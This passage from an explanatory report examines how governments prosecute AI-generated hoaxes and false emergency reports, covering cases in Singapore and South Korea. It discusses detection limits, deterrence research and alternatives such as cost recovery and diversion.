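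OECD's *South Korean Prosecution Mobilizes Against AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2026) reports that prosecutors mobilised 600 investigators against AI-generated falsehoods before the June 2026 local elections. That figure measures effort rather than results, and there appears to be no public total of the deepfake prosecutions that followed. The government had also promised the maximum legal penalties, according to OECD's *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content*. Yet the first case referred to the authorities under the new rule on deepfake falsehoods ended in the 2-million-won fine in Ulsan, as Lee Bo-ram reported.

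South Korean police do not always separate AI fakes from other falsehoods in crackdowns outside elections either. In March 2026, after an "intensive crackdown" on fabricated information, Seoul police sent prosecutors the cases of two men in their thirties. One of the falsehoods was that 37 lower halves of corpses had been found (Financial News' *Distributors of False Claims About 'Fake Presidential Statement'* (2026)). Police said the crackdown covered macros "and other technical methods", so these cases cannot be counted as AI fakes without further evidence.

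The most relevant figures for false reports come from police emergency lines. South Korean police recorded roughly 4,200 false calls to 112 in 2022 and 5,200 in 2023. These are calls that police identified as false, not convictions, and most callers presumably used only their voice. Maryland's court figures for the year to June 2022 predate the widespread use of AI image generators, so they could serve as a baseline, but only if the state later recorded which cases involved AI.

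### How police find the maker

To convict someone over a fake, prosecutors must show that the picture was false and that the accused made it or knowingly sent it. AI-detection software can help show that a picture is false, but it is little help in identifying who made it. In the known cases, police and officials identified people mostly through phones, accounts, cameras and witnesses.

The Singapore case shows that AI detection tools may matter little. The national water agency, PUB, ran the crocodile picture through several and got "inconclusive" results, according to CNA. The screenshots on the landscaper's phone settled the question, and because his supervisor had reported the picture, PUB had only a few people to question.

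The landscaper used Gemini, and Google says it puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in images Gemini makes. It is unclear whether PUB's tools could read that watermark or whether the copy PUB received still had one. Other detectors look for statistical patterns typical of AI images, but those patterns can weaken when someone compresses a picture or photographs it on a screen. An inconclusive result is not evidence that a picture is genuine.

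A positive result can also be misleading, especially if fakes are rare. Suppose a rescue service receives 1,000 photographs, of which 10 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. It would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine photographs. More than four-fifths of the flagged pictures would be real, so a dispatcher who ignored every flagged picture would leave dozens of people with real emergencies without help.

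Visible watermarks are more useful when they survive. The watermark on the photograph of the damaged car in Cicero helped expose the claim at once, but a more careful person could have cropped it out. Cameras can show that an event never happened, as they did in Lake Mary. In Daejeon, they also helped police find the man behind the wolf picture.

Older investigative methods still work on hoaxes made without AI. A man in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, photographed a 43-centimetre toy crocodile on a rock in a park so that it looked large and dangerous. Police found him because he was the source of the Facebook story, and he confessed, according to Taiwan News. An AI-generated image posted from the same account would have been no harder to trace.

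Deleting evidence can lead to a further charge. Lim (2026) reports in *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting* that the landscaper faced his second charge because he had deleted the crocodile image and the app he had used. Deleting a picture from a phone also does not remove the copies other people received, and an AI company may still have records of the request.

Hoaxers who plan ahead are more likely to avoid being caught. They can run a free image generator on their own computer, which leaves no chat history with a company and perhaps no watermark, then post the picture from a new account through a service that hides their location. Police might still trace the account or find the computer, but this would take more time and expertise than most short-lived hoaxes justify. Even the person who contacted foreign ministers while posing as Marco Rubio has not been publicly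 identified.

Enforcement probably falls hardest on impulsive pranksters, because a person who shows a fake to a colleague is easier to find than a stranger who sets out to disrupt a city. Such strangers may never appear in a table of cases, and longer sentences would not help the police find them.

### Does certainty or severity deter?

Criminologists generally find that a greater chance of being caught deters crime more reliably than a longer sentence. Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research. He found weaker evidence that a greater chance of prison after conviction deters crime.

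In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records to test whether harsher punishment deters crime. Young offenders there face much harsher punishment once they turn 18. If they responded strongly to the threat of prison, serious offending should have dropped sharply at that birthday. The odds of offending fell by only about 2%, and the results ruled out a fall of 11% or more.

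Evidence on how the certainty of being caught affects crime comes from Buenos Aires, where the government posted police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions after a bombing in 1994. Thieves could see the guards and immediately understand the risk. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky reported that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks compared with unguarded ones, with little effect even a block or two away.

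People who make hoaxes with AI may behave differently from car thieves and young felons, and no comparable study of them seems to exist. The research on those groups still gives reason to doubt that raising a maximum sentence from three years to five would deter many hoaxers. Many pranksters probably do not know the maximum, and some may not realise they are committing a crime.

Publicity could matter more, because people who hear about a widely reported arrest learn that police treat a fake emergency as a crime and can trace at least some of those responsible. TechSpot's headline about the landscaper's case, *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026), gave the combined maximum, but the eventual sentence was about 1% of that. Reports that exaggerate the likely penalty might deter some people from hoaxes, but they could also give the idea to others who had never considered one.

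Research on false-news laws does not show whether they reduce lying. *Chilling Legislation* (2023), by Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw, examined laws against false information that 78 countries had passed or amended between 2011 and 2022, but it studied the laws' effects on the press and did not measure their effect on how often people lied.

### Alternatives to prosecution

Authorities can make hoaxers repay public services for the cost of responding. Florida's false-report law and the U.S. federal hoax law require this after a conviction, while German services may be able to recover costs without one. The North Bethesda deal required a $1,000 payment without a conviction, but it is unclear whether that covered the cost of sending eight police cars.

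Cost recovery could discourage genuine callers who are unsure what they have seen, because they might face a large bill. Limiting it to people who knew their report was false would avoid most of that problem. It would still be a poor remedy against someone with no money, and a rich prankster might be willing to pay the bill to make a popular video.

Taking the proceeds is a better fit for people who make fakes for money. Police froze the illicit profits of a South Korean YouTuber who had made false AI videos, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Spark Misinformation, YouTuber Prosecuted in South Korea* (2026). This appears to be the Busan case. A freeze takes effect long before any sentence and keeps the money available in case a court orders its confiscation. It would not affect someone who posted a fake for fun.

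Teenagers are the strongest candidates for diversion, meaning a warning, counselling or a class instead of a court case. A student near the Thai city of Pattaya admitted using AI to make a picture of a crocodile in a flooded school, which led the authorities to inspect the school (Khaosod English's *Student admits creating AI crocodile photo that sparked school panic* (2026)). A criminal record could harm the student more lastingly than the picture harmed the school.

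There is good evidence for diversion in general. In *Police-initiated diversion for youth* (2018), David Wilson, Iain Brennan and Ajima Olaghere reviewed 19 evaluations and estimated that if half the young people processed in the usual way reoffended, about 44% of those diverted would. The studies covered ordinary youth crime rather than AI hoaxes, so the benefit for hoaxers could be larger or smaller. Diversion would not suit a teenager who repeatedly sends armed police to someone's home.

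Checking a picture before acting on it could prevent the disruption without punishing anyone. When a photograph of a crocodile in Malaysia's Kinta River went viral, checks found pictures of other animals at the same spot, including a hippopotamus. According to Sinar Daily's *Was it AI?*, the state wildlife department's director called the photograph a fake.

Singapore's officials had more reason to take a reported crocodile sighting seriously, because real crocodiles had appeared near Sentosa and Keppel Bay that spring (Singh, 2026, *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police*). PUB received the report at about 3 p.m. and announced the following night that the picture was fake. Keeping rowers off the water until then was a sensible precaution, though better checks might have shortened the search.

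Asking the sender for more proof is not always enough. Chua reported that the landscaper used AI again when his supervisor doubted him. A second witness or a nearby camera is better evidence because the hoaxer does not control them. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that a forensic examination "may be done" when police investigate an edited photo, but the search may already be over by then.

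Verifying reports before responding can save many trips, as American police found with burglar alarms. Rana Sampson's police guide *False Burglar Alarms* describes how Salt Lake City began requiring a private guard to confirm most alarms in person before police would respond. Police dispatches to alarms fell by about 90%, partly because police stopped going to unconfirmed ones. Most of the false alarms came from faulty equipment or careless owners. An ambulance service cannot wait for a guard when someone may be drowning, so it has to send a crew and check the picture while the crew is on its way.

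### Do these laws reduce deception?

No published data appear to show that these laws reduce deception of the authorities with synthetic media. Known cases show that prosecutors can obtain convictions, and official figures show that police in some countries often use related laws, but neither measures deterrence.

A useful study would need counts of false reports before and after a legal change, both from the place that changed its law and from a similar place that did not. Police and rescue services would have to record whether each false report included AI-made material and how they established that. They would also need to record fakes whose makers they never found.

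The effect of South Korea's new fines for false 112 calls, in force since July 2024, is hard to isolate because image generators improved rapidly over the same period and the fines apply nationwide, which leaves no unaffected region for comparison. A drop in recorded false calls could mean that fewer people were lying or that police were recognising fewer of the lies.
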